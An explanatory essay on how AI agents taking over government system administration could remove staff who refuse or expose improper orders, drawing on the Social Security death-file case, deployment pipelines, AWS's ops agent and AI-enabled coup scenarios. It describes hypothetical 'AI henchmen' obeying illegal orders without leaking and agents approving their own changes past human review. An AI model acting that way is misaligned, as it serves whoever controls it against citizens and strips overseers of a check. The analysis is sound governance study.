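# AI agents as government system administrators, and who could still refuse an order

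## What government system administrators can refuse to do

A system administrator is a person with the access needed to run, change or stop a computer system, including its databases. Agencies that pay benefits, collect taxes or keep registers of people employ administrators directly or hire them from contractors. Ministers and caseworkers rarely have the same access, so an order from the top of government often reaches citizens through an administrator. Some administrators have delayed, declined or exposed orders they believed to be illegal. They could lose the chance to do so if their work is taken over by AI agents, which are AI models that use tools such as a command line to work towards a goal over many steps.

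### What an administrator controls

Unlike other staff, administrators have privileged access, meaning credentials that allow changes ordinary users cannot make. A benefits clerk can correct the address in one claimant's file, while an administrator can use one script to change the address in a million files. The administrator can do this in production, the live systems used to make payments, keep records or make decisions.

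| Under the administrator's control | What that control allows |
|---|---|
| Accounts | Creating a login, widening or narrowing what its holder can see and change, locking someone out |
| Records in bulk | Adding, altering or deleting entries across a whole database |
| Payment files | Building, holding or releasing the batch of payees, amounts and account numbers that goes to a treasury or bank |
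| Deployments | Putting a new version of a program into production, or going back to the old one |
| Logs | Keeping, reading or erasing the record of who changed what, and when |
| Backups | Restoring earlier data, or destroying the copies that would make restoration possible |

Suppose a minister orders an agency to stop paying a certain group of people. The payments run as a scheduled job. At a set hour, software selects every record that meets the conditions for payment, writes the payees into a file and sends the file off. It will keep selecting the same people after the order is signed, until someone with privileged access edits the conditions, marks the records, removes the names from the file or halts the job. Someone also has to decide which data fields identify the group, what happens to a spouse paid through the same account, and whether to test the change on a small sample first,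 and whoever makes those decisions sees the list of people affected.

US senators Blumenthal and Warren (2026) released a disclosure and sworn declaration by Jeremiah Schofield, a former senior executive at the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions and disability benefits. His account describes this work in unusual detail, though it gives only one side and relies partly on anonymous colleagues. In spring 2025, the agency's technology office began adding death dates to more than three million records of people who would have been over 115 years old. The systems could not process them all at once, so staff ran them overnight, hundreds of thousands at a time, over several months. The dates went into the Numident, the master record of everyone who has applied for a Social Security number. They then passed automatically to the Death Master File, a list of the dead that banks,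 employers and other agencies consult.

According to Schofield, when a living person is recorded as dead, their benefits stop, their bank accounts freeze and they can no longer work legally. One date field can thus cut a person off from several institutions at once, yet it had little protection. The Washington Post's *Trump administration overrode Social Security staff to list immigrants as dead*, published in April 2025, reported that employees had been warning management since February that anyone with the right permissions could mark a person dead without evidence of the death. Managers considered a fix that would have required more proof but did not put it in place.

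### The four parts of refusal capacity

Access makes an administrator necessary for carrying out an order, but the administrator can act as a check on it only with refusal capacity. This is the ability to recognise an order as improper, decline it, make the refusal hard to get round, and tell someone outside.

Whether administrators recognize an improper order depends on how much of it they see. A technician who receives a list of identification numbers and an instruction to change a code may not know what the change is for. Whether they refuse depends on the consequences they expect, and a refusal can be partial. Schofield declared that he did not block the entry of invented death dates for people who would have been at least 120 or so. He said he considered the entries contrary to regulation, but he feared for his job and the people were almost certainly dead. Whether a refusal stops the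 order depends on who else can carry it out. If a colleague has the same credentials, the refusal may delay the order by only an hour. Reporting the order helps only if it reaches a court, legislator, inspector or journalist who can act on it.

An official could use all four equally well to obstruct a lawful order out of dislike for it, which is one reason some people would rather place the check outside the agency.

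### René Carmille and the punch cards

René Carmille was an army comptroller who headed the national statistical service of Vichy France, the regime that collaborated with the German occupiers. His service used punch-card machines, the forerunners of computers, to sort and count information from paper forms. About 110,000 of the forms it held belonged to the Commissariat-General for Jewish Affairs, the Vichy body responsible for anti-Jewish policy. According to La Jaune et la Rouge (2020), the alumni magazine of his engineering school, Carmille delayed the processing of these forms for as long as he could by giving spoken instructions. Three years of stalling produced only an anonymous, harmless count, which his staff had still not finished when he was arrested in February 1944.

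English-language readers are more likely to have read a different story. Marginal Revolution's *Hacking the Nazis* (2017), a blog post, repeats a claim from the engineering newspaper *The Institute* that Carmille reprogrammed his machines so that they would never punch column 11, the column for religion. The post credits him with saving thousands of Jews from deportation. According to the French magazine, question 11 was used only to excuse a few young people who had declared themselves Jewish from Vichy's compulsory youth camps. As an alumni magazine, it has reason to praise Carmille, yet it makes the more modest claim and gives details, including the two regional offices that shared the forms. The delay is therefore safer to believe than the reprogramming, though how many lives it saved is unknown.

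Carmille had all four parts of refusal capacity in some measure. He knew whose forms they were. He declined without ever saying no, and gave his instructions aloud rather than on paper. He was presumably hard to replace, because a successor would have had to learn both the machines and the true state of the backlog. He also had people to tell, though only in secret. By the usual account, he sent a colleague to London in September 1943 with a sample of Vichy's new identity card and a card-punching machine. He gained three years in which the commissariat got no usable list out of those forms.

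He had also helped to create the danger. Public Sénat, the French Senate's television channel, noted in presenting a documentary about him that he had multiplied files on the French population at the risk of their serving the policy of collaboration. He was secretly using the same data to identify nearly 300,000 men who could fight when the liberation came. The same machines gave him the power to obstruct and to do harm, and the outcome depended on how he chose to use them.

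### The Social Security death file

In April 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security asked the Social Security Administration to stop certain immigrants from using their Social Security numbers, and the agency did so by recording them as dead. The White House told the Post that all of them, roughly 6,000 people, had criminal records or links to terrorism, but supplied no evidence of the links. Its press secretary said the step protected the benefits of citizens. The list included a 13-year-old. Staff checked some of the youngest people on the list against the data they normally use for criminal history and found nothing.

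Greg Pearre oversaw the agency's databases and hundreds of technologists. Three people familiar with the events told The Washington Post that he had told Scott Coulter, the newly installed chief information officer, that the plan was illegal and cruel and might declare the wrong people dead. The agency entered 6,100 names on a Tuesday. That Thursday, security guards walked Pearre out of the building, and the agency put him on paid leave. It added another 102 names the same day.

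Pearre recognised the problem and said no to the person in charge. Getting round him took two days at most. He declined to comment to the press, and the public learned of his objection from 15 other people, including current and former officials, who spoke to the Post.

Schofield's disclosure helps to explain why the objection made so little difference. His office, on the operations side of the agency, had received the same request. He consulted the agency's lawyers, who agreed that it was illegal, and his office refused. While he and his colleagues were still looking for a lawful alternative, someone in the chief information officer's department made the change on Coulter's instruction. Analysts in that department had wanted several days to check the names. Coulter told them that the White House was calling him about the list, demanded the entries that day and threatened to give the job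 to a member of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team associated with Elon Musk. The analysts finished by the next morning and flagged about 40 records in which the details did not match. Everyone entered received the same date of death, 8 March 2025. Schofield's office learned of the change when field offices began asking what to do about people who were recorded as dead but had come in alive.

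Two departments could write to the same field, so if one refused, the other could still act. Leland Dudek, the acting commissioner at the time, seems to have understood this. ProPublica quoted a since-deleted post in which he took pride in going around the chain of command to connect DOGE with "the people who get stuff done."

A second list, with 2.7 million names, arrived in late April. Schofield and a deputy checked a sample of 25 and found that nearly all were citizens or lawful residents, and that none was dead. He refused again, asked Homeland Security to recheck its data, and discussed with the lawyers a milder code that would send people to a Social Security office without declaring them dead. The agency later stated that it never added the 2.7 million names to the death file, according to The Washington Post's *Trump officials planned to mark 2.7 million living people as dead* (June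 2026). Schofield's refusal was at most one of several causes of that outcome. By then the agency's lawyers had already objected to the practice and newspapers had exposed the first list, and his superiors shut him out of later discussions.

The agency also reversed the first list. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Social Security Administration misclassifies certain immigrants as dead* records that nearly three dozen people had proved they were alive by mid-April, and that in early June 2025 the agency changed its records so that the whole group, about 6,300 people, no longer appeared as deceased. Schofield does not know who ordered the reversal. Publicity and the obvious absurdity of the entries probably did more than any refusal inside the agency, which suggests that the fourth part of refusal capacity can matter even after the first three have failed. But it worked slowly here. Schofield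 went to the senators only in June 2026, months after he had retired, and none of the colleagues he approached would confirm his account on the record.

During Donald Trump's first term, a White House aide asked the same agency for data on employers suspected of hiring undocumented immigrants. The general counsel's office judged that the search would break the law and refused, and the matter ended there. The lawyers in 2025 gave much the same kind of advice, but this time the leadership was prepared to find somebody else to do the work.

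### How the technologists became the ones left

Both cases depended on people who ran data systems, for a structural reason. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) follows two Dutch agencies as computers took over their decisions. Officials handling student grants had once known many of their applicants. They estimated a shopkeeper's income when the accounts were poor, rang students to ask how they were getting on, and sometimes turned a student down because the head of the department had seen him arrive by car. By the early 1980s the computer proposed each decision and the official pressed a button to accept it. After a new law in 1986, clerks typed in the forms and the computer decided. Ten years later applicants were starting to enter their own data, and the clerks were being phased out.

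Speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990 a police officer, then a prosecutor and then a judge could each weigh the circumstances of a case. Afterwards a camera photographed the number plate, a central agency's computers issued the fine, and no official looked at the case unless the driver appealed. A driver could no longer persuade a prosecutor to lower the fine by proving that a road sign had been missing.

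Bovens and Zouridis named the stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy. At the system level, three groups remain: the people who design and manage the systems, and the legal specialists who work with them; the managers; and the staff who answer questions and handle complaints. Discretion moves to the designers, who must decide what a vague term in a statute means before a program can apply it. The designers of the student grant system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected.

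They worried that designers were making policy with nobody checking them, and they counted the end of the caseworker's whims as a real gain for the rule of law. They were not writing about refusal, but their account has a clear implication for it. When several hundred officials each decide their own cases, an improper order works only if most of them go along with it, and an official who refuses protects at least the people whose cases she handles. When one system makes the same decisions, a small team can carry out the order with a single change, so the technologists are the insiders best placed to stop it.

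Bovens and Zouridis confined their argument to large agencies that process routine cases under if-then rules, and made no claim about teaching, nursing or most policing. *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020) also acknowledged research by Jorna and Wagenaar, which found that front-line staff in automated agencies keep some room for interpretation, though it is less visible. But computers already decided 77% of Dutch child benefit applications in 2014 and about 90% of the 11 million tax returns filed each year. Software engineers' discretion seemed to have grown since 2000, although ministers and senior managers still had formal authority over what the engineers built.

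The number of people who could refuse an order matters, as well as their access. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, compared the civil service to ballast because a new president's orders often have little effect until they change what many public servants do, and those servants usually outlast presidents. Automation like that at the Dutch agencies had already removed much of this workforce and left the rest in the technical departments.

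Zouridis and colleagues remarked in passing that artificial intelligence would in turn replace the software engineers and data analysts. If they are right, an official's order could change records without going through anyone who might recognise it as improper, delay it or report it. That raises the question of whether anything should replace those workers' ability to refuse, and who would control the replacement.

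## How administration moves from typed commands to AI agents

Software has been taking over parts of administrators' work for decades, usually to save time and prevent mistakes. Each step has changed when a person has to make a decision. An administrator who types commands decides as she enters each one. With newer tools, she may instead write a description of the system, review a colleague's description, or set limits for an AI agent. An official who wants to stop payments to a list of people therefore needs different help depending on how the agency runs its systems.

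### Scripts and desired-state files

In the oldest method, an administrator logs in to a server, types a command, reads the result and types the next one. A script is a text file of such commands that the computer runs in order. Scripts run so fast that a mistake in one can damage a million records overnight. If a script fails halfway, someone has to work out which records it processed. A person still writes the script, starts it and checks what happened.

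Infrastructure as code replaces the list of steps with a description of the result. Engineers describe servers, networks and databases in text files, and software reads the files and applies them. The same method works for scheduled jobs. A benefits agency might keep this invented file for its weekly payments:

```
payment_job:
  program_version: 4.2
  runs: Thursday 02:00
  pay_if: status = "active"
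  skip_list: none
  send_to: treasury
```

The file records the desired state, or how the system should be. A program compares it with the actual system and prints a plan listing the differences. If someone accepts the plan, an apply step makes the changes. If the file and the system already match, the plan is empty.

Suppose an engineer changes the fourth setting, `skip_list`, from `none` to `list_0731`, the name of a separate file that holds the numbers of 4,000 recipients. The plan would look something like this:

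```
payment_job will change:
  skip_list:  none  ->  list_0731
1 setting to change, 0 to add, 0 to remove
```

After the apply step, Thursday's job leaves out 4,000 people, although nobody has edited their records or changed the rule for who qualifies. A reviewer who looks only at the plan sees one changed setting. He has to open the list to learn how many people the change affects or who they are.

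Engineers normally keep such files in a version control system, which stores every past version. Google Cloud's *Automate and manage change* recommends this because it shows who changed what and when, and lets a team go back to an earlier version. The guide also says that the result will be the same whoever carries out the deployment. An inspector or a court could use the history as evidence of an improper order. But the files also make administrators easier to replace, because a new engineer can read them to learn how a system works.

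### Pipelines and reconciliation loops

Many organisations no longer let engineers run the apply step themselves. They use a deployment pipeline, software that automatically tests an approved change and puts it into production. An engineer proposes an edit to a file, automated tests run, a colleague reviews and approves the edit, and the pipeline applies it with its own credentials. Gruntwork, a company that sells infrastructure tools, advises customers to let nobody make changes any other way. Gruntwork's *The CI / CD Pipeline is the only path to prod* makes an exception for the few administrators who set up the pipeline, who keep break-glass access. This is emergency human access to an otherwise automated system, and it is normally logged and reviewed.

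Teams can configure whether a colleague has to approve each change. Some release any change that passes its tests, without further approval. Others require someone to approve it first. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, sells a tool for this, and its *Run an automation that requires approvals* describes a step that halts an automation until designated people approve or deny it. Whoever can edit the automation can presumably remove that step. Tests are no substitute for a reviewer here, because they would typically check that the payment job runs and produces a valid file, but not whether the agency may lawfully skip 4,000 people, unless someone had written a test for that.

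A pipeline acts when someone changes a file, while a reconciliation loop runs all the time. It reads the desired state, measures the actual state, corrects any difference, and repeats after a short wait. Engineers use these loops because servers crash and people make manual changes they forget to record. If a server fails at night, the loop starts another before anyone wakes up.

The loop would also undo resistance. If an administrator alarmed by the skip list logged in with break-glass access and set it back to `none`, the loop would detect a few minutes later that production differed from the file and restore the list. To make her correction last, she would have to edit the file under her own name, where a reviewer could reject the change, or switch off the loop, which would probably set off an alarm. René Carmille's years of stalling in Vichy France worked because his superiors could not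 easily compare the real state of the work with what they had ordered, a comparison that a reconciliation loop makes every few minutes.

Some engineers who build these systems do not expect people to disappear from them. In a handbook chapter, *The Evolution of Automation at Google*, Google prefers automation to manual work in most cases, but would rather have a system that needs neither. It also warns that thoughtless automation can cause as many problems as it solves. In a conference talk on access to production, Beekley described a ranked list of ways to make a change, with engineers told to use the highest one that will do the job. Beekley kept a place for direct human access because daily work keeps turning up changes that nobody predicted.

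### From self-tuning databases to administrative agents

Unpredicted changes need judgement, and software first took over judgement in narrow areas. A database administrator used to study slow queries and decide whether to add an index, a lookup structure that saves the database from reading every row. A self-tuning database can measure how long queries take, add an index, and remove it if a before-and-after comparison shows no improvement. It chooses among a few kinds of adjustment and evaluates them only by speed, so it would treat a query that removes 4,000 people from a payment file like any other query and might speed it up.

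An administrative agent is an AI agent that holds privileged access and does a system administrator's work. It can handle a wider range of problems because a language model can read error messages, program code and written instructions. When an alert arrives, the agent collects evidence, works out a likely cause, writes a change, applies it and checks the result. Infrastructure as code makes this much easier because the system's description is already text that a model can edit, and a pipeline already exists to carry the edit into production.

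AWS has published designs that connect these parts. In AWS's example, a notice that software needs an upgrade starts an agent, which investigates and writes a specification for the change. Kiro, a coding tool, then edits the files and opens a pull request, the standard way to propose a change for review. A failed deployment triggers a new diagnosis, a message to the operator and another pull request, without a person having to start any of it. A person can still reject the pull request if the agency has kept that review step.

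Another AWS post gives an example of what an agent could miss. A program keeps restarting because it runs out of memory, so an agent doubles its memory. That is a reasonable fix at a quiet time, but AWS suggests it may not be when a new version is halfway through its release. The error messages are the same in both cases. The facts that make an order illegal are likewise unlikely to appear in a server's logs.

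### What the AWS agent does alone

AWS (2026) made its administrative agent, AWS DevOps Agent, generally available on 31 March 2026 and has since renamed it AWS Ops Agent. It starts work when an alert or a ticket arrives. An AWS engineer quoted in InfoQ's *AWS Announces General Availability of DevOps Agent for Automated Incident Investigation* said that nobody needs to prompt it. The agent can investigate systems on Amazon's cloud, Microsoft's cloud, and in a customer's own data centre.

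At launch, the agent mainly investigated. AWS later let it make changes too. AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, a set of permissions for changes that an operator has approved, dates from 23 June 2026. The manual's update log, *Document history*, lists the feature itself under 25 August.

| Task | Does a person approve it each time? |
|---|---|
| Start an investigation when an alert arrives | No |
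| Read logs, measurements, code and deployment records that the customer has connected | No |
| Identify a probable cause and write a repair plan | No |
| Review proposed code changes for risks to production | No, once the customer has set it up |
| Produce scheduled reports, such as a daily check for slow database queries | No, once the customer has set it up |
| Change something in the customer's AWS account | Yes |

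*I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations (agent actions)*, a post on the blog of the Japanese consultancy Classmethod, describes how the last row works. The customer first registers a role, a named set of permissions that limits what the agent can ever be allowed to do, and switches the feature on. An operator must approve every operation that changes something each time it runs, and the agent then gets temporary permissions that cover only the approved operations. According to AWS's log, since December 2026 operators have also been able to run a repair plan one stage at a time, stop it partway and roll back its changes.

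Microsoft's comparable agent has read-only access until the customer gives it a role that allows changes. Microsoft describes making a fix as "Ask agent, approve, done". In both products, the agent diagnoses the problem and drafts the change, but a person still decides whether to make it. An operator who approves dozens of sensible repairs a week may come to understand the system less well than the engineer who used to make them, and so be less likely to notice a repair that isn't sensible.

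AWS reported that customers who tried the agent before its release saw repair times fall by up to 75%, investigations run 80% faster and the agent find the right cause 94% of the time. The announcement does not explain how these results were measured. One of the success stories also gives reason for caution, because AWS appears to have published conflicting explanations of the same fault. Zenchef, a restaurant software company, had a fault during a company hackathon, and the agent traced it in 20 to 30 minutes. The launch announcement attributes the fault to wrongly set access permissions on a server, while AWS's later product page attributes it to a new version of the code that could not handle a value in the database. One account may be a correction of the other.

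InfoQ also reported that developers on Reddit complained about the lack of an accountability model. It quoted Corey Quinn, a cloud-cost consultant, who joked that the agent does the on-call engineer's job "except it won't passive-aggressively Slack the team about it afterward" (Slack is an office messaging service). An engineer who complains to colleagues about a strange late-night job also alerts them to it, while an agent leaves a log, which helps only if someone reads it.

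### Removing people as a security aim

Speed is one reason to automate this work. Another is that security specialists regard people with privileged access as a danger, and some organisations have set out to have fewer of them.

Edward Snowden, a contractor who had worked as a system administrator for the US National Security Agency (NSA), leaked classified files in June 2013. That August the agency's director, Keith Alexander, told a conference in New York that it was cutting its system administrators "by about 90 percent". The Fiscal Times put the number of administrators at about 1,000 and said the purpose was to reduce the number of people who could see secrets. In Nextgov's *NSA Will Replace Potential Snowdens With Computers* (2013), Alexander complained that the agency had put people "in the loop" of tasks that machines probably did better. Silicon UK's *NSA To Lay Off 90 Percent Of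 Its System Administrators* reported that the agency had always planned to automate much of its data-centre work and would now do so faster.

Schneier (2013) replied in *NSA Increasing Security by Firing 90% of Its Sysadmins* that computer systems need trusted people to run them, that an agency the size of the NSA would need thousands of them, and that some would be whistleblowers.

Events over the next three years support his view. Congress asked the Department of Defense (DoD) to check the NSA's reforms, and the DoD Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) gave the results. The NSA had built a new model of system administration that limited each person's access according to their tasks. It had also declared in July 2013 that it had finished reducing the number of people with privileged access, but it could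 not show auditors how many there had been before or after, and it no longer had the spreadsheet it had used to count them. According to the DoD Inspector General, officials took access away from some users and told them to reapply by email, and the total then rose steadily until at least May 2016. The public version omits the numbers, and privileged users are a wider group than system administrators, so the audit does not settle how many administrators left, but it does show that the NSA failed to cut the number of people with privileged access despite a strong motive to do so.

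*Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019) describes Google's rule that every change to production must be made by automation, checked first by software, or made through an emergency "break-glass" route that leaves an audit trail. The rule is meant to guard against typing errors and against engineers who intend harm or whose credentials have been stolen. With 14 engineers looking after each service, 100 services would give 1,400 people dangerous access. If each had a one in a thousand chance of causing a major outage, the chance of at least one outage would be above 75%, compared with less than 1.4% for a single team of 14. From a sample of past failures, Czapiński and Wolafka estimated that the rule could have prevented or softened about 13% of the outages they considered relevant.

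Their design puts a program called a safe proxy between engineers and production. When an engineer asks for an action, the proxy sends the request to a colleague for approval. Once the colleague approves it, the proxy carries it out and records who did what and why. If the approval service breaks down, an engineer can give a reason and ask to act alone, and that request should alert the security staff.

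This makes refusal weaker in one way and stronger in another. An administrator can no longer stop an improper payment job on her own, because the proxy cannot distinguish her from a saboteur. But a second person must also agree before anyone can start the job. At the Social Security Administration, one department could add death dates after another had refused. A rule like Google's would have required an approver, but it would have helped only if the chief information officer could not choose the approver.

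Amazon Web Services (AWS) has gone further with the machines it rents out. Its virtual servers run on hardware and software called Nitro. AWS states that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host, read the memory of a customer's server or reach the data stored for it. Staff repairing a host can use only a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customer data. AWS hired NCC Group, a British security consultancy, to check these claims, and quotes it as finding no gaps "as a matter of design". That finding covers the system's design and does not certify every machine in use.

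AWS presents this kind of restriction as protection against "inadvertent or even coerced disclosure". A technician who cannot read a customer's data cannot hand it to a government that threatens him. The same restriction also prevents him from noticing anything wrong in the data or passing it to a journalist.

The Nitro restrictions apply to Amazon's staff, so an agency that rents the servers can still give its own administrators full access. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes how a customer with very sensitive data might shut out its own administrators as well. AWS's *Nitro System security in context* describes strict control of physical access to data centres, which suggests that people still work in them.

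### One payment order under three arrangements

Suppose a minister tells the benefits agency to suspend payments to the 4,000 people on `list_0731` before Thursday's run, and the legal basis is doubtful.

If the agency works by hand, the minister's office sends the list to the head of payments, who gives it to a database administrator. She has to ask which field to change, write a script, test it on a few records and run it. She sees the names while she works and has several days to ask a lawyer. If she refuses, the agency has to find someone else who has the same access and knows the database well enough to avoid stopping the wrong payments.

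With a pipeline and human review, an engineer uploads the list and changes one line. The tests pass, a colleague approves the edit, the pipeline applies it, and a reconciliation loop keeps it in place. Two people have taken part and left their names in the history, which makes the order slightly harder to carry out quietly. But the job takes minutes and little special knowledge, and whoever manages the repository can decide who counts as a reviewer.

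In the last arrangement, the agency has an administrative agent that can approve changes that would otherwise need a human reviewer. An official types the instruction and attaches the list. No technical employee has to do anything, because the agent finds the right file, edits the line, reads the test results, approves the change and reports that it is done.

AWS requires an operator to approve each change its agent makes, but the approval is a message between programs. AWS's *ApprovalAction* defines it as a small data structure, marked APPROVED or REJECTED, that lets the paused agent continue. A customer could probably write software to send it automatically. Leaving aside how reliable such an agent would be, removing the human operator may depend more on policy than on engineering.

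All three arrangements still involve other people. In the table below, "root credentials" means the master login to a system or cloud account, which can override other permissions.

| Who | By hand | Pipeline with human review | Agent with approval rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official who gives the instruction | Must act | Must act | Must act |
| Administrator or engineer | Must act | Must act | Does not need to act |
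| Approver | Must act only if the agency requires approval | Must act | Does not need to act |
| Holders of root credentials | Can intervene | Can intervene | Can intervene, and can take away the agent's access |
| Holders of break-glass access | Rarely a separate group | Can intervene, but the loop may undo it | Can intervene, but the loop or the agent may undo it |
| Vendor engineers | Maintain the software | Maintain the pipeline and cloud | Maintain these and the service that runs the model |
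| Data-centre staff | Keep the machines running | Keep the machines running | Keep the machines running |
| People who train the model | No part | No part | Have already influenced what the agent will refuse |

In the last column, almost everyone who remains affects the order by doing their normal work. A data-centre technician could unplug a server, but he doesn't know that it holds a skip list, and unplugging it might stop everyone's benefits. Vendor engineers may be unable to see the data at all. The holder of the root credentials could reverse the change in minutes if she knew about it, but nothing in the process requires anyone to tell her. The people who trained the model finished their part months earlier, without knowing that this minister or this list would exist.

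Somebody also had to give the agent its approval rights. That administrator probably did so for an ordinary reason, such as faster repairs at night, long before anyone drafted a doubtful order. Granting those rights approved every later instruction in advance. An administrator who would have refused to suspend these 4,000 people may therefore have helped make the suspension possible.

More people find out afterwards. Treasury staff may notice the payment file is smaller than last week's, and clerks will meet claimants whose money has not arrived. Field offices at the Social Security Administration learned of the false deaths that way, after the agency had recorded them.

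"No human insiders" can therefore mean that an order takes effect without anyone inside the agency, apart from the official who gives it, having to understand it or do anything. Some people will still have the power to stop the system, because machines need repairs, credentials expire, contracts come up for renewal, and someone will always hold the master login. Together they could shut the whole system down, but they would have to stop every lawful payment to block one improper suspension.

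## The view that obedient AI administrators would remove a check

An official who needs other people to carry out an order has to consider whether they will agree. Schneier and Sanders warned in 2025 that AI could remove this constraint. They wrote that if AI replaced most civil servants, executives could "instantaneously alter the behavior of the government". A leader could make an automated welfare programme favour one group over another by changing a single prompt, the written instructions given to an AI model. The leader could also direct an immigration agency to investigate and detain particular people with one instruction, or have a regulator start or stop watching a particular company on a whim.

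Laws always leave room for judgement, and at present many officials exercise it. To change how they use it, a new leader may have to dismiss and replace tens of thousands of them, which is slow and hard to hide. Schneier and Sanders suggested that Donald Trump's purge of the civil service might be the last time a president needs to do this, because a successor could swap one AI for another or edit its rules. They were also concerned that the companies that build the models could change how a model behaves without the public noticing, and that politicians could pressure those companies.

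### Arendt on rulers and their helpers

The political theorist Hannah Arendt made an older version of this argument, about soldiers, in *On Violence* (1969). She distinguished power, which belongs to a group and lasts only while the group acts together, from violence, which depends on weapons and other tools. Governments have always had much better weapons than rebels, but she argued that this helps them only while soldiers and police are willing to use them. When they are not, the weapons can change hands, as they did within hours during the Hungarian revolution. During the 1968 student revolt in France, Charles de Gaulle travelled to Germany and made concessions to win the support of his own generals. Arendt remarked that he would never have had to leave Paris if commands had been enough.

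Arendt concluded that no government had ever rested on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler who governs by torture needs secret police and informers. Slave owners, whose slaves always outnumbered them, relied on one another's support. Arendt thought only robot soldiers could change this, because they would "eliminate the human factor completely" and might "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased". In *Reflections on Violence*, a version of the essay printed in February 1969, she predicted that they would replace human soldiers "within a very few years". Armies still depend on people more than half a century later, so her prediction was badly wrong about the date.

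Arendt was writing about armies and revolts, but a benefits office doesn't need its own soldiers to coerce people. An agency can cut off a person's income or open a tax investigation by changing a record, and police and courts already exist to enforce the result. Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinions, made this point about AI in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*. He argued that a loyal AI bureaucracy would require no advances in robotics and no genius-level intelligence, because governments already have a monopoly on violence.

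Some human helpers would remain after an agency automated its administration. In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz applied Arendt's passage to military drones and acknowledged that somebody has to build, program and maintain them. He thought these workers would be a weaker restraint than soldiers, because an electrician can justify doing his job much more easily than a secret agent can justify arresting dissenters. The same is probably true of vendor engineers and data-centre staff.

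### Loyal workforces and AI henchmen

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar applied the idea to whole governments in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They described an AI workforce as "singularly loyal" if it obeys one person or a small group. A head of state who replaced government employees with such a workforce would no longer face refusals or leaks by staff. They were especially worried about bodies that exist to check the leader, such as electoral commissions.

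In one of their invented scenarios, a popular president announces that AI will take over work throughout the executive branch. He demands that the systems put his directives first and make only minimal checks for legality. Newspapers object and officials resign, but he goes ahead, and the courts allow it under pressure from him. He gets a loyal workforce without a coup, through what looks like an ordinary, if controversial, modernisation programme.

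In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained that helpers can restrain a leader before anyone refuses an order. Someone trying to gather power has to offer supporters an ideology or a plausible justification, so he can't be completely brazen. A count of refusals would miss the orders that leaders never gave for fear of how their staff would react. Helpers can also withdraw their support later. Davidson cited a military coup in Ghana after which discontent spread so widely that the new rulers handed power back to a more democratic government. He thought sufficiently powerful AI might have let those rulers replace the people who would not cooperate.

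Forethought assumed AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as military planning and cyberattacks, well beyond anything available in 2025. Suspending payments to a list of people requires much less capable AI. Barak thought existing models were arguably able, or nearly able, to automate many functions of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency.

Fear of punishment is another restraint on human officials. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) used the term "AI henchman" for an agent that is loyal to its principal, the person or body whose instructions it follows, and willing to break the law on its behalf. They started from a hypothetical case in a US Supreme Court dissent, in which a president orders Navy commandos to assassinate a political rival. Even if the president were immune from prosecution, the commandos would have a legal duty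 to refuse and could go to prison if they obeyed. AI agents have "no innate fear of punishment". O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan suggested that if developers trained agents for loyalty, the agents might "fear" disloyalty more than anything a court could do.

In their other example, AI henchmen at the IRS could choose political opponents for tax audits without leaving any record of a conscious decision to do so, so the victims would have little evidence for a constitutional challenge. Suing the government might not help either, since US law gives it and its officials broad immunity.

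Officials also fear their superiors, which weakens the argument about fear. Jeremiah Schofield let invented death dates into the Social Security records partly because he was afraid of losing his job. An agent has no salary or career to lose, so a minister could not frighten it into complying. But he could have it retrained or replaced, and the old agent would not go to a newspaper, as a dismissed employee might.

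Barak was concerned about that silence as well as about obedience. He described an army of agents that "will not leak, whistleblow, or disobey an illegal order" and would be loyal to whoever controlled their training or prompts. He also explained why well-designed agents might fail. Suppose each AI agent at the IRS would refuse to audit someone for political reasons. An agent that receives one name and one tax return may have no way of knowing why its superiors picked that name. A human auditor reads the news after work and may notice that everyone on her list belongs to the same party, but a language model, in Barak's description, exists only for the duration of a task.

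An agency could give its AI agents memory between tasks and access to other cases. An agent that reviewed every audit together might then notice a pattern that no single human auditor could see. But an official who wanted to hide the pattern would have a reason to have agents handle each audit separately.

### How likely a staff is to stop an order

All these writers assume that if enough people are involved, somebody might refuse. The protection this gives depends on how many of them must act and whether they decide separately. The calculations below illustrate this with invented probabilities.

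Suppose an improper suspension of payments needs ten people. One finds the right data fields, another writes the change, another approves it, and so on, and the order fails if any of them refuses. Each refuses with probability 0.1, and none influences the others. The order goes through only if all ten comply:

```
chance that all ten comply      = 0.9^10     = about 0.35
chance that the order fails     = 1 - 0.9^10 = about 0.65
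```

If one refusal is enough to stop an order, ten people who each independently refuse one time in ten would stop about 65% of such orders. If ten copies of one AI model did the same jobs and refused at the same rate, but always decided alike, they would stop only 10%, because the other copies' refusals would never add to the first.

But if any one of the ten can do the whole job, the official can ask each in turn until somebody agrees, and the order fails only if all ten refuse. For independent people, the probability of that is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. The identical copies still stop the order 10% of the time, because if one refuses, they all do.

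| Invented example: chance that the order is stopped | Ten independent people | Ten identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| All ten must act | About 65% | 10% |
| Any one of them can do it | One in ten billion | 10% |

Identical decision-makers weaken the check when all of them must act to carry out an order, but strengthen it when any one of them is enough. Schneier and Sanders had something like the first case in mind, with discretion spread across many officials. The Social Security Administration in 2025 was closer to the second case, because only one of two departments had to agree.

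If a leader can replace people who refuse, the human check can become about as weak as that of the identical copies. Suppose each of the ten jobs has one substitute, who also refuses with probability 0.1. A job then remains undone only if both people refuse, which has a probability of 0.01. The chance that the order fails somewhere drops from 65% to 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%, slightly less than with the identical copies. With two substitutes for each job, it drops to about 1%.

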